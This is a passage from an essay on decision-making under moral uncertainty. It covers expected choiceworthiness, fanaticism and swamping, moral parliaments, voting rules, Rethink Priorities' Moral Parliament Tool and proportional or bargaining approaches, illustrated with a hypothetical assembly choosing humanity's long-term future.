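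The equal credences are also only for illustration, and Moorhouse and MacAskill would probably not choose them. They argue that if a view limits the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small by comparison that value still grows almost in proportion to the resources people use. Common-sense utopia can be worth 0.8 only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes. Such views can rank a gamble above one that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. People who find this a serious defect will move credence to the unbounded view. That favours the upside-focused option on most of the scales in the table, but on the scale from extinction to the best future, even 99% credence in the unbounded view would not be enough for that option to win.

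A commenter called OscarD suggested to MacAskill and finm another way to limit value, which is to multiply a world's average well-being by a function of its population that rises ever more slowly. This would fall between the total and average views that divide the world assembly. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this type, and that it too would have to be about the difference humanity makes. He added that it would probably make near-term extinction look very good, because OscarD had placed no similar limit on how bad a world could be.

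The table includes only views that assign magnitudes, so it could not include stewardship. These views also rank every pair of prospects, which a footnote in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a "very substantive" assumption.

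## Can a view held with little confidence take over because its stakes are high?

On the pairwise scale, a credence of 8% in the unbounded view was enough for the upside-focused option to win. Under MEC that figure can fall much further, because stakes have no upper limit. *Swamping* happens when one view's stakes outweigh those of all the others in most decisions. *Fanaticism* is more extreme. A rule is fanatical if a view with any credence above zero can determine the choice, provided its stakes are large enough. A view with a credence of 30% may swamp the rest without anyone finding this strange, but under a fanatical rule a view with a credence of one in a trillion could do so too.

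MacAskill and colleagues describe a case of swamping that involves total utilitarianism, which counts everyone who might ever live, and prior-existence utilitarianism, which counts only people who exist whatever we decide. Both views count people alive today, so it is natural to assume that a present person's well-being matters equally on both. That assumption gives an exchange rate between the two views that is much less arbitrary than any available for total and average utilitarianism.

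About 7 billion people were alive in the example. Human beings have existed for 200,000 years, and the average mammalian species lasts one to two million years. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that if we have a one in ten chance of lasting that long, we should expect another 10 to 20 trillion people.

Suppose the assembly can either give each of the 7 billion people alive now one unit of well-being or ensure that 10 trillion future people exist, each with one unit. The first option is worth 7 billion units on both views. The second is worth 10 trillion on the total view and nothing on the prior-existence view. MEC therefore favours the second option if the credence in the total view is above 7 billion ÷ 10 trillion, or 0.07%.

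Real choices rarely determine whether the whole future happens. The next table gives the credence needed when the second option only raises the chance that the future people will exist. It also includes a much larger future, because MacAskill and colleagues point out that any real chance of spreading beyond Earth would greatly increase the expected number of people.

| Increase in the chance that the future people exist | 10 trillion people | 10 quintillion people |
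|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 0.07% | 0.00000007% |
| 1 percentage point | 7% | 0.000007% |
| 0.01 percentage points | never enough | 0.0007% |

With the smaller future, swamping depends on how much the assembly can change the odds. If it can change them by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it should help present people even if it is certain of the total view. With the larger future, the total view determines the choice in every row, even when the assembly's credence in it is close to zero.

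When a hospital chooses between two treatments for its current patients, the two views agree, so the credence in each doesn't matter. They disagree about whether it is good to create more people, which is most of what is at stake in a choice between futures like Garden and Expansion. If an assembly debated the total view for years and lowered its credence in that view from 30% to 1%, MEC would usually still give the same answer.

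### Should higher stakes carry more weight?

MacAskill and colleagues don't think swamping shows anything wrong with the comparison between the two views. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere by starting a self-sustaining fusion reaction in its nitrogen. Until physicists had done extensive calculations, this hypothesis would have swamped any estimate of the test's expected value. But it would have been absurd to conclude that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seemed. MacAskill and colleagues think the same is true of moral views, and that a view on which more is at stake should have more weight. They note that Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who studied the total and average views in depth, are also inclined to accept swamping.

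They find it worrying that maximizing an expectation could require someone to pursue an option with almost no chance of doing any good, but they consider this a problem for decision theory in general. Even a person with no moral doubts should give some probability to a heaven that admits only churchgoers, or to a future science that produces astronomical amounts of good. They expect the best solution for those cases to work for moral uncertainty too.

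Teller's example is a good reply to anyone who objects to swamping as such, but it is less reassuring for an assembly whose members disagree. Physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, and their results made the hypothesis much less likely. No known calculation would lower credence in the total view from 1% to one in a billion. The physicists also agreed about how bad it would be to lose the planet, which is the kind of question that divides the assembly. If a member thinks that people who never exist lose nothing, then on her view the 10 trillion units that MEC credits to the other side don't exist.

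Infinite stakes cause a further problem. For any option, a cautious person will have a little credence in some view on which it is infinitely right and in another on which it is infinitely wrong (absolute prohibitions are one source of such views). Every option's expected choiceworthiness is then undefined, so MEC gives no guidance.

### What it costs to ignore small chances

An obvious response is to disregard very unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

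- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- A *timid* theory permits someone to pass up an arbitrarily large gain in order to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

A series of trades shows why it is hard to avoid all three. Start with a guaranteed good future. Each trade makes the future ten times as good but multiplies the chance of getting it by 0.99, so each looks attractive on its own. After 2,000 trades, the future on offer is 10^2000 times as good as the original, but the chance of getting it is about one in 540 million. Someone who accepts every trade and has transitive preferences must prefer this gamble to the guaranteed future, which is reckless. Someone who stops along the way turns down a tenfold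 gain to avoid a slightly higher risk, which is timid. Stopping would look even more timid if each trade offered a millionfold gain. Someone who accepts every trade but still prefers the guaranteed future to the final gamble has intransitive preferences.

Timidity and recklessness are familiar from ordinary life. In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis considers it unreasonably timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

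MEC is reckless if the assembly has any credence in an unbounded view and fixes that view's exchange rate with other views in advance. An assembly that ignored every view with a credence below one in a million would be timid. A view just above the cut-off could determine the whole choice, then lose all influence after a tiny drop in credence, even if nearly everything of value were at stake according to that view.

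Some philosophers think recklessness is the best of the three. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) is about choices like this one, from Harris's *Summary* of the paper. You can give £1,500 to a charity that distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life. Or you can give it to a project that hopes to simulate brains on computers, which might allow valuable life to continue indefinitely but is probably physically impossible. Fanaticism favours the second charity if the possible gain is large enough. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to turn down intuitively attractive trade-offs. They must also either be inconsistent in how they rank pairs of lotteries with the same structure or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings will also depend on remote events that their choice can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

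If value is bounded, the right choice about the future can depend on how many happy lives there were in the past, including in ancient Egypt. Suppose the value of the world is n ÷ (n + 1), which is always below 1, where n is the number of happy lives ever lived, in hundreds of billions. We can either add a hundred billion happy lives for certain or take a 35% chance of adding a trillion. If there have been a hundred billion happy lives so far, the certain option is better, because it adds 0.167 in expected value and the gamble adds 0.146. If there have been two hundred billion, the gamble is better, because it adds 0.090 and the certain option adds 0.083.

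Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, reaches a weaker conclusion. He argues that one can't fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up one of three plausible principles: that preferences don't form cycles, that one should prefer a prospect that is better in every case (in a minimal version), and that any outcome could be better or worse. But he thinks a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious premises.

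These arguments are strongest when all the prizes are on one scale of value. In the series of trades, nobody disputes that each prize is ten times as good as the last. Under moral uncertainty, a prize may be enormous on one view and worthless on the others, so someone can turn it down because she rejects how value is being compared across the views, without being timid about risk.

### Cures borrowed from decision theory

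MacAskill and colleagues expected decision theory to supply a solution that would also work for moral uncertainty. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this. One popular solution puts upper and lower limits on a rational person's preferences, so that a tiny chance of a huge prize can't decide her choice. But limiting her preferences doesn't limit the moral views she is unsure about. On the total view, one more happy person always adds as much value as the last, so if the assembly puts a ceiling on that value, it is no longer considering the total view. Baker points out that the problem returns if even one unbounded view has any credence at all.

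Another solution is risk aversion. Under a rule that squares probabilities, a credence of one in 100,000 counts as one in ten billion, but a view can make up for this if its stakes are 100,000 times larger. To prevent this, the rule would have to round small probabilities down to zero. It would then treat a lottery that carries a tiny chance of doom and otherwise pays a penny as if it were simply a penny.

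Baker thinks it is more plausible to leave the moral views unchanged and apply a ceiling when combining them. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate view and 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

| Option | Moderate view | Fanatical view | MEC | With a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 | about 5 |

MEC selects the second option, although the person is almost certain that the first is better. The last column shows the scores after Baker applies a function that hardly changes small numbers but never goes above 100. With these scores, the first option wins.

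However, the ceiling hides differences that ought to matter. Suppose she has a credence of 0.49 in a view that scores option A at 100,000 and option B at 0, and 0.51 in a view that scores A at 0 and B at 10,000. Far more is at stake on the first view, but the ceiling reduces both large scores to 100, so B wins because the view favoring it has slightly more credence. A higher ceiling would fix this example, but the same problem would arise with larger scores.

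Some decision theorists say that we can ignore a possibility if we know it is false, even when our credence in it isn't exactly zero. This works well for *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical amount of good in return, because you know he is lying. Baker argues that we don't have similar knowledge about high-stakes moral views. Amplified views are the hardest to rule out, because the usual ways of testing a moral theory don't distinguish them from the originals.

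Variance voting and other forms of normalization prevent fanaticism, but Baker argues that they go too far, making MEC completely insensitive to intuitive differences in stakes. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, she should spend much more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling and drinking cocktails. But if she normalizes the two views, they get equal weight in determining what she should do.

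That is too strong for broad normalization, where a view still has more influence over the decisions that matter most to it. But Baker is right that a view gets no extra influence for having higher stakes across the board. Supporters of equal say want exactly this result, and they could reply that Dudeism has half the credence and so deserves half the influence. No way of rescaling the two views can satisfy both them and Baker. (MacAskill and colleagues would probably not normalize here, since the stakes of the two views seem comparable.)

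Borrowing a number system from mathematics doesn't solve the problem of infinite stakes either. Some systems let us add and subtract infinite quantities, which would give every option a definite expected value. But a small fraction of an infinite number is still larger than any finite number, so the views with infinite stakes would decide everything. Baker writes that if we accepted this, looking for moral theories with ever greater infinities would become a top priority, and the search would lead us into comparative religion and mysticism. He thinks MEC compares badly with rules that avoid fanaticism, among which he includes My Favourite Theory and the moral parliament.

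### Cutting off the extremes

A different approach is to keep averaging but leave out extreme scores. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) first define fanaticism formally. Suppose new views with a total credence of at most k, where k is less than one half, are added to a set of moral views, and the other credences are reduced in proportion. The new views *dominate* if a rule then ranks the options just as it would on the new views alone, and differently from how it would on the original views alone. The rule is *k-fanatical* if, for any original views and any set of options, some new views would dominate. If this holds for every k, however small, they call the rule "Pascalian".

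They prove that MEC is Pascalian. Maximin is also Pascalian, because it ignores credences and picks the option whose lowest score on any view is highest.

They illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. In the right room, someone has collapsed and will die without help. Four people live in the left room, but there is only a 50% chance that they are home. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian view, on which going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a deontological view, on which going left scores −10,000 and going right scores −1,000, because abandoning the person in plain danger would be a grave wrong. MEC gives −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right.

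Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives:

- *Highest trimmed mean.* For each option, put the views in order of the scores they give it. Discard the lowest-scoring views, up to a total credence of k, and do the same at the top. Average the scores that remain and choose the option with the highest average.
- *Highest median.* For each option, find the middle score, with no more than half of the credence above it and no more than half below. Choose the option with the highest middle score.

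If k is 0.1, the trimmed mean drops the deontological scores and the robot goes left. It also goes left under the median. Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean isn't fanatical for credences up to k but is for higher ones, and that the median isn't fanatical at all.

Neither rule takes into account why a score is extreme. Suppose the assembly must decide whether to launch probes that will settle other star systems or wait a century. It has a credence of 0.2 in each of five views, four of which favour launching. The fifth implies that launching would be a catastrophe, because the settlers would bring wild animals and spread the animals' suffering across the galaxy. Suppose the fifth view is correct.

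| View or rule | Launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 8 | 5 |
| View 2 | 9 | 5 |
| View 3 | 10 | 5 |
| View 4 | 12 | 5 |
| View 5 | −1,000 | 5 |
| MEC | −192 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.2 | 9 | 5 |
| Median | 9 | 5 |

Under MEC, the assembly waits. Under the trimmed mean, the scores of −1,000 and 12 are dropped and the probes leave. They would also leave if the fifth view's score were minus a million. Trimming prevents a needless delay if the fifth view is false, but it drops that view's score even if the view is true. Waiting, however, gives supporters of the fifth view another century to persuade the others, while nobody can call the probes back once they leave.

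The result also depends on k. If k is 0.1, the trimmed mean keeps the fifth view and the assembly waits. Szabo and colleagues favour a moderate k and acknowledge that less fanatical rules respond less to stakes. Under the median, which is the extreme case, a view with just over half of the credence decides everything.

The result of trimming can also depend on how we count the views. Suppose k is 0.2 and a view with a credence of 0.25 gives an option its lowest score. The view has too much credence to drop, so it keeps all its influence. If we divide it into two variants with the same scores and a credence of 0.125 each, the rule drops one of them and the view loses half its influence, even though nobody has changed their mind.

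Like the cautious rule, the trimmed mean and the median depend on how the views' levels compare, which can't be determined from interval-scale views alone. Szabo and colleagues assume that such comparisons make sense.

### Being unsure about fanaticism

Someone who rejects fanaticism may still think there is a small chance that it is right. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that this is enough to make her act like a fanatic most of the time. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that value is bounded, and she has three options:

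- A gives her 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- B gives her 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- C gives her a one in a googol chance of infinite value if value is unbounded. (A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros.)

B seems better than A, because it is hard to see why a limit on value should make 50,000 units worth more than 10 billion. C is better than B, because both pay out only if value is unbounded, and the argument assumes that any chance of infinite value then beats a finite amount. So C is better than A. Bentham's Bulldog uses similar chains of options to argue against views that ignore small risks, and claims that the conclusion holds even for someone whose credence in fanaticism is one in ten billion.

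In a reply, Michael O'Connor objected that we can't count value the way we count apples. He added that even if each theory did assign numbers to outcomes, we would have no reason to think the numbers were on the same scale. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument doesn't need a common unit, only the judgement that some good outcome on one view is better than some good outcome on another.

This answer works against a sceptic who is willing to make a few comparisons, but the judgement that B is better than A is already a partial exchange rate. Someone who gives every view the same range will reject that judgement. If the best outcome on the unbounded view is infinitely good, then 10 billion units cover none of that view's range, while 50,000 units cover at least a little of the bounded view's. A is then better than B, and also better than C if the limit on value isn't absurdly high. Bentham's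 Bulldog thinks that preferring A to B is even worse than giving up transitivity. A supporter of equal say would accept that preference to stop one view from taking over.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that a similar argument could show that deontology dominates consequentialism, or the reverse, because the two theories differ fundamentally about what is valuable. If that is right, uncertainty about fanaticism might settle a dispute between the three utilitarian views in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, but not a dispute that includes stewardship.

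Baker finds a related difficulty for anyone who avoids fanaticism by applying a ceiling. Suppose the second option in his example is infinitely good on the fanatical view. It is then infinitely better than the first option under MEC, but about 5 points worse with the ceiling. If the person has some credence in each rule and weighs the rules by what is at stake on each, she will choose the second option, as MEC recommends, and the ceiling will make no difference. Baker doesn't say that she has to weigh them this way, since there is no accepted theory of how to choose between decision rules. She could instead hold that people should follow the correct decision theory, even if they aren't sure which one it is. The members of the assembly would then have to agree on the correct decision theory, and those who favour the total view would have an obvious reason to prefer one without a ceiling.

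## Does a moral parliament treat rival views fairly?

A moral parliament limits the power of high-stakes views without putting a ceiling on value, because a view doesn't get more delegates when its stakes are higher. In a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) offered the idea as "a kind of metaphor" that he and Toby Ord thought was roughly right but not fully specified.

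In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoists win most votes, but the utilitarians can give up their influence on other matters in return for the few concessions they care about most. This person might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

Newberry and Ord turned the metaphor into a procedure:

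1. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence. In a parliament of 100, a view with a credence of 0.4 has 40.
2. Common sense determines the motions, each with a list of options.
3. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to back a compromise.
4. Each delegate casts one vote per motion, believing that a lottery will decide it and that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. This is *proportional chances voting*.
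5. There is no lottery. The option with the most votes wins.

With a real lottery, 51 delegates couldn't dictate to the other 49. Even a small group's votes would affect the odds, so other delegates would have a reason to bargain with it. But an option that nearly everyone rejects could win the draw. To avoid that, Newberry and Ord follow Bostrom's version, in which the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, so the method has to stipulate that the imaginary delegates don't.

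### What the hidden vote does to minorities

We can test the procedure on the world assembly's total and average views. Garden scores 10 on the total view and 90 on the average view, Expansion scores 90 and 10, and Cluster scores 55 on both. Suppose the total view has 40 delegates and the average view has 60. Without a deal, the delegates expect a 60% chance of Garden and a 40% chance of Expansion. The expected score is therefore 42 on the total view and 58 on the average view.

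The total view's 40 delegates now offer to vote for Cluster if 40 of the average view's delegates do the same. The expected lottery becomes 80% Cluster and 20% Garden, worth 46 and 62 to the two sides, so both accept. Cluster gets 80 votes and wins. MEC selected Garden at these credences, so the example supports Newberry and Ord's claim that a parliament is better at finding compromises. The parliament also needs no exchange rate, because each side compares the lotteries only by its own scores.

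The result is different if the total view has 20 delegates and the average view has 80. Both sides still favor the same one-for-one swap, because it raises the total view's expected score from 26 to 28 and the average view's from 74 to 76. But Garden beats Cluster by 60 votes to 40, so the total view scores 10, the same as if it had no delegates.

Bostrom wanted the imagined lottery to remove the artificial 50% threshold that gives a majority bloc absolute power. In this example, it only lowers the threshold, because with one-for-one swaps a minority still needs more than 25 delegates to change the outcome. If Cluster scored 45 on both views, no swap could benefit both sides, and Garden would win even if 49 delegates opposed it.

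A minority's protection therefore depends on whether a good compromise exists, and often one may not. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide by Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises donors, suggests as a rule of thumb that a project will work as a compromise only if, by each view's standards, it is at least half as promising as that view's favourite. According to the guide, there are likely to be few such projects when one view prioritizes animals, another people alive today and another future generations.

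The hidden vote also brings back a problem that Newberry and Ord thought they had avoided. They point out that if ten kinds of utilitarianism agree about a choice, their 90 delegates vote alike, whether we count them as one party or ten. But the kinds may disagree slightly. Suppose we remove Cluster from the assembly with 60 delegates for the average view, and half of the 60 prefer one version of Garden and half another. Each half votes for its own version because it expects a lottery, in which it would gain nothing by switching. Expansion then wins with 40 votes against 30 and 30, although 60 delegates rank both versions of Garden far above it. Delegates who knew the real rule would have united behind one version.

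A real lottery would avoid both problems, but a view with a credence of 1% would then have a 1% chance of determining the whole long-term future. I think that risk is too great when nobody can repeat the draw.

### Views that trade and views that refuse

Bostrom's utilitarians got their way by trading, which requires more than one decision. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion that tried to formalize the idea, described a parliament with only one decision to make. Option A is vastly worse than option B on one theory, but a tiny bit better on another theory that is slightly more probable. The delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins. The parliament resists fanaticism in the same way, but here the theory with much more at stake has a credence of almost one half.

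Others in the discussion suggested that the delegates could negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or that the agenda could include dummy bills that nobody will carry out. Either change would give the high-stakes theory's delegates something to offer. But the terms of the trade would then depend on imaginary decisions that somebody would have to choose.

Trading works better when there are several decisions. Suppose the assembly must decide whether to develop the Earth or keep it wild, and whether to settle other stars or stay at home. The numbers measure how much each decision matters to a view, on that view's own scale.

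| View | Delegates | The Earth | Other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 | develop, 1 | settle, 10 |
| Conservationist | 40 | keep wild, 10 | stay, 1 |

Without a trade, the delegates expect 6.6 for the total view and 4.4 for the conservationist view. If each side gives way on the decision it cares less about, the Earth stays wild, people settle other stars, and each view gets 10.

Now suppose that, on the conservationist view, voting to settle other stars is wrong whatever one gets in return. Its delegates refuse to trade and lose both votes. The conservationist view gets 0 and the total view gets 11, slightly more than it would have got by trading. The credences haven't changed, but the conservationist view has lost everything because its delegates won't trade some votes. The rules still give every view the same opportunity to bargain, as a defender could point out, but that opportunity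 is much less useful to people who think bargaining over such things is wrong.

Threats are another difficulty. In a comment quoted in the discussion, Bostrom said that delegates should not engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord had not fully specified what this rules out. Suppose one delegate in a hundred represents strict negative utilitarianism and votes for human extinction as the surest way to end suffering. The total view's delegates, who believe a lottery will decide the outcome, see a 1% chance of losing an enormous future and would concede a great deal to change that vote. This is ordinary bargaining if the vote is sincere and blackmail if it is a bluff, but the offer looks the same either way. A view with very little credence could thus gain influence because so much is at stake according to another view.

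### Setting the agenda

Newberry and Ord describe a case in which three views have a third of the delegates each and rank three options in a circle. Here it is with the assembly's futures:

| Rank | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Garden | Cluster | Expansion |
| Second | Cluster | Expansion | Garden |
| Worst | Expansion | Garden | Cluster |

View 3 might belong to people who want either bold expansion or a wild Earth and think a compromise between them is worse than both. When the delegates compare two futures at a time, two-thirds prefer Garden to Cluster, two-thirds prefer Cluster to Expansion, and two-thirds prefer Expansion to Garden.

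If the parliament votes on two futures and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Starting with Garden against Cluster leads to Expansion, starting with Cluster against Expansion leads to Garden, and starting with Expansion against Garden leads to Cluster. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore pick any of the three. Leaving a future off the list can also decide the result. For example, Garden wins if Expansion is left out. Voting on all three in one motion makes order irrelevant, but it produces a three-way tie unless some delegates strike a deal.

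Newberry and Ord regard these cycles as a major theoretical defect. They also think that avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily involves something like them, because of Nick Beckstead's earlier result that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive.

The size of each motion matters too. Suppose three views with equal numbers of delegates vote separately on three projects:

| View | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | All three |
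|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| View 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| View 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Every project passes by two to one, yet rejecting all of them would have been better according to all three views. Economists call such a series of choices *dominated*. This happens because delegates who meet separately for each project can't give way on one project in exchange for getting their way on another.

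The parliament could avoid this by making one decision about everything. Its delegates would then see that approving all the projects is worth −1 on every view and rejecting them all is worth 0. But twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations, and a decision about a whole lifetime would involve options that nobody can foresee. Newberry and Ord accept that such a parliament, even if sound in theory, would give little or no practical guidance.

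They fall back on common sense and say that a person should convene her parliament when a decision has non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. But which decisions have non-trivial stakes depends on the moral view. Kira's choice of dinner is a small matter if only human welfare counts, but a serious one if pigs and clams count too. If she convenes the parliament only for decisions that are moral problems by common sense, delegates for the views furthest from common sense will get the fewest chances to vote. Bostrom had also left the rule for setting the agenda undefined.

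### Choosing a voting rule

Newberry and Ord only tentatively prefer proportional chances voting. Impossibility theorems show that every voting method has at least one important theoretical defect, and experts don't agree on which is best in practice. Newberry and Ord say that fully specifying an acceptable parliament may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government.

They also show that several rival methods are parliaments with different procedures. My Favourite Theory gives absolute power to the party with the most delegates. MEC is range voting, in which every delegate scores every option and the highest total wins, with no deals or strategic voting. The range of scores delegates may use replaces the exchange rate. This helps in comparing the methods, but it means that someone who agrees to hold a moral parliament hasn't yet rejected any of them.

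Each rule also favours some kinds of view. Under approval voting, delegates approve every option they find good enough, and the option with the most approvals wins. Rethink Priorities notes that this tends to disadvantage fanatical views, whose delegates approve only their favourite options. Approval voting can also select an option that 50% of voters find merely acceptable over one that 45% think is by far the best. Ranked-choice voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, until one option has a majority. An option that everyone ranks second is therefore eliminated in the first round. When a group of voting experts voted on voting methods, approval voting came first, and plurality voting, which Newberry and Ord use for the final count, got no votes. Their delegates negotiate beforehand, which may remove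 some of plurality voting's faults, but not the vote-splitting between versions of Garden.

### The same delegates under different rules

In 2024, Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, a web program for dividing a budget between charitable projects. Users choose worldviews and give each a number of delegates. A worldview is a set of weights between 0 and 1 for matters such as which species count, whether future people count and how much risk is acceptable. The original version has 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a scale, which measures how much good the project would do if one valued all its effects, and a breakdown of who would benefit.

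In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues apply the tool to a local government with a grant to fight COVID-19. They estimate that 10% of the benefits of research on a new vaccine would go to people alive now and 90% to future people. The "Rule of Rescue" worldview gives present people a weight of 1 and future people a weight of 0, so 10% of the project's benefits count on this dimension. The "Social Engineer" worldview, which aims to improve the health of future societies, uses weights of 0.25 and 1, so 92.5% of the benefits count.

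The government can fund vaccine research, outreach to encourage people to take existing vaccines, antiviral drugs for severe cases, air filters in schools or enforcement of mask rules. The parliament has six delegates, each representing a different worldview. Four of these worldviews are a utilitarian view, a libertarian view, one that aims to give everyone the freedoms and resources to flourish, and one that aims to make up for past injustice. Clatterbuck and colleagues give all the projects the same scale, so the scores differ only because of moral disagreement. The table assumes that each additional dollar does as much good as the last.

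| Method | What the parliament funds |
|---|---|
| MEC | Vaccine research only |
| Borda voting (points for each place in a ranking) | Vaccine outreach only |
| Approval voting | Vaccine research and outreach only |
| Moral marketplace (each view spends its own share) | Each view's favourite, with one-sixth of the budget per view and nothing for mask rules |
| Maximin (best result for the least satisfied view) | All five projects, fairly evenly |
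| My Favourite Theory | No result, because all six views tie |

Vaccine research gets the whole budget under MEC because the utilitarian and Social Engineer worldviews value it so highly. Under approval voting, only half the voters approve of the winning allocation.

The results also change under the assumption that each additional dollar does less good than the last. Clatterbuck (2025) reports in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* that, with the same six views, MEC then gives only a slight majority of the money to vaccine projects, and maximin leans towards antivirals.

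Rethink Priorities also found that different methods produced different results in a parliament modelled on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can. Two-thirds of the delegates are utilitarians of various kinds. The parliament divides money between nine projects on global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. My Favourite Theory strongly favours preventing catastrophes, MEC splits the money between shrimp welfare and a project on AI, and ranked-choice voting gives it all to shrimp welfare. Approval voting and the marketplace spread it widely.

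Raising the stakes also affects the rules' results differently. In a parliament that represents every worldview equally, a campaign to raise awareness of threats to humanity does poorly under MEC, bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities multiplies the campaign's scale by ten, MEC and bargaining favour it, but approval voting still doesn't.

These examples use invented projects, and Rethink Priorities says its own team found it hard to agree on the numbers. The tool doesn't test Newberry and Ord's procedure, because none of its eight methods is proportional chances voting and it can't model deals that extend over time. It does show that the number of delegates alone determines little about the outcome. The tool represents a moral prohibition as a deduction from a project's score, which Clatterbuck and colleagues admit may misrepresent absolute prohibitions.

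They suggest asking participants which methods seem fairest, and having them rank the methods' recommendations without knowing which method produced which. The survey could reveal some agreement about procedure, but the blind ranking probably wouldn't, because a libertarian who dislikes mask rules will prefer whichever budget leaves them out.

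## Would dividing resources among the views be fairer than choosing one future?

When a rule selects a single future, people who favour another one may get nothing they value. The moral marketplace in Rethink Priorities' tool avoids this by giving each view part of the budget, and some large donors already do something similar. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away billions of dollars, and their grant-making organization, Open Philanthropy, allocates some of the money to each of several "worldviews". In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) call the idea behind this practice Proportionality. Under Proportionality, a person with a credence of 0.3 in a moral view should use 30% of her resources as that view recommends.

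### A budget for each view

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022) describes an investment banker who plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings. She has 60% credence that global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 40% credence that it is far better to help future generations by fighting climate change. Suppose that, on each view, a dollar does five times as much good at the favoured charities as at the others. If she gives h% to global health and the rest to fighting climate change, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8h, so under MEC she should give everything to global health. Lloyd thinks she should give 60% to global health and 40% to fighting climate change.

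His *property rights theory* treats each view as an imaginary owner:

1. Each owner receives a share of the resources equal to the credence in that view.
2. The owners can spend their shares, trade them or sign contracts about later decisions.
3. The decision-maker does whatever the owners' choices add up to.

The banker's two owners have nothing to gain from trading, so she splits the money 60 to 40. If several deals would benefit everyone, Lloyd tentatively favours judging each deal by the lowest rank any owner gives it. With three possible deals, one that every owner ranks first or second would be chosen over one that some owner ranks last.

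Lloyd also gives a reason not to treat moral views like bets. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can expect good and bad luck to even out, which helps justify maximizing expected value. Moral mistakes don't even out this way, because a false view is false in every decision. This weakens the case for MEC, but it doesn't show that every view should get a share of the resources.

Contracts about later decisions lapse if credences change. Suppose the total view's owner gives up control of the Earth this century in exchange for other star systems in the next. If by then the assembly has lost most of its confidence in the total view, Lloyd would recalculate the whole sequence with the new credences, and the owner might get very little in return. He thinks this is right, because a person shouldn't be governed by beliefs she has abandoned. But it means an assembly couldn't rely on bargains that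 take centuries to complete.

### Bargaining without a common scale

Dividing resources can also waste them. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is giving away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the shares that go to each, the value of her donations is

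Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each view's representative spends half the money on its favourite programme, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both views. If they agree to spend everything on bed nets, the result is worth 3 on both. Plant (2022) had already suggested in *Wheeling and dealing* that representatives should bargain in this way, each with resources in proportion to the credence in their view.

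When more than one deal would benefit everybody, the theory needs a way to choose between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use Nash bargaining, with the credences as exponents. For two views, it selects the option a with the highest value of

(u₁(a) − u₁(d))^p₁ × (u₂(a) − u₂(d))^p₂

Here u₁(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a on the first view, p₁ is the credence in that view, and d is the disagreement point. An option is excluded if it is worse than d on either view.

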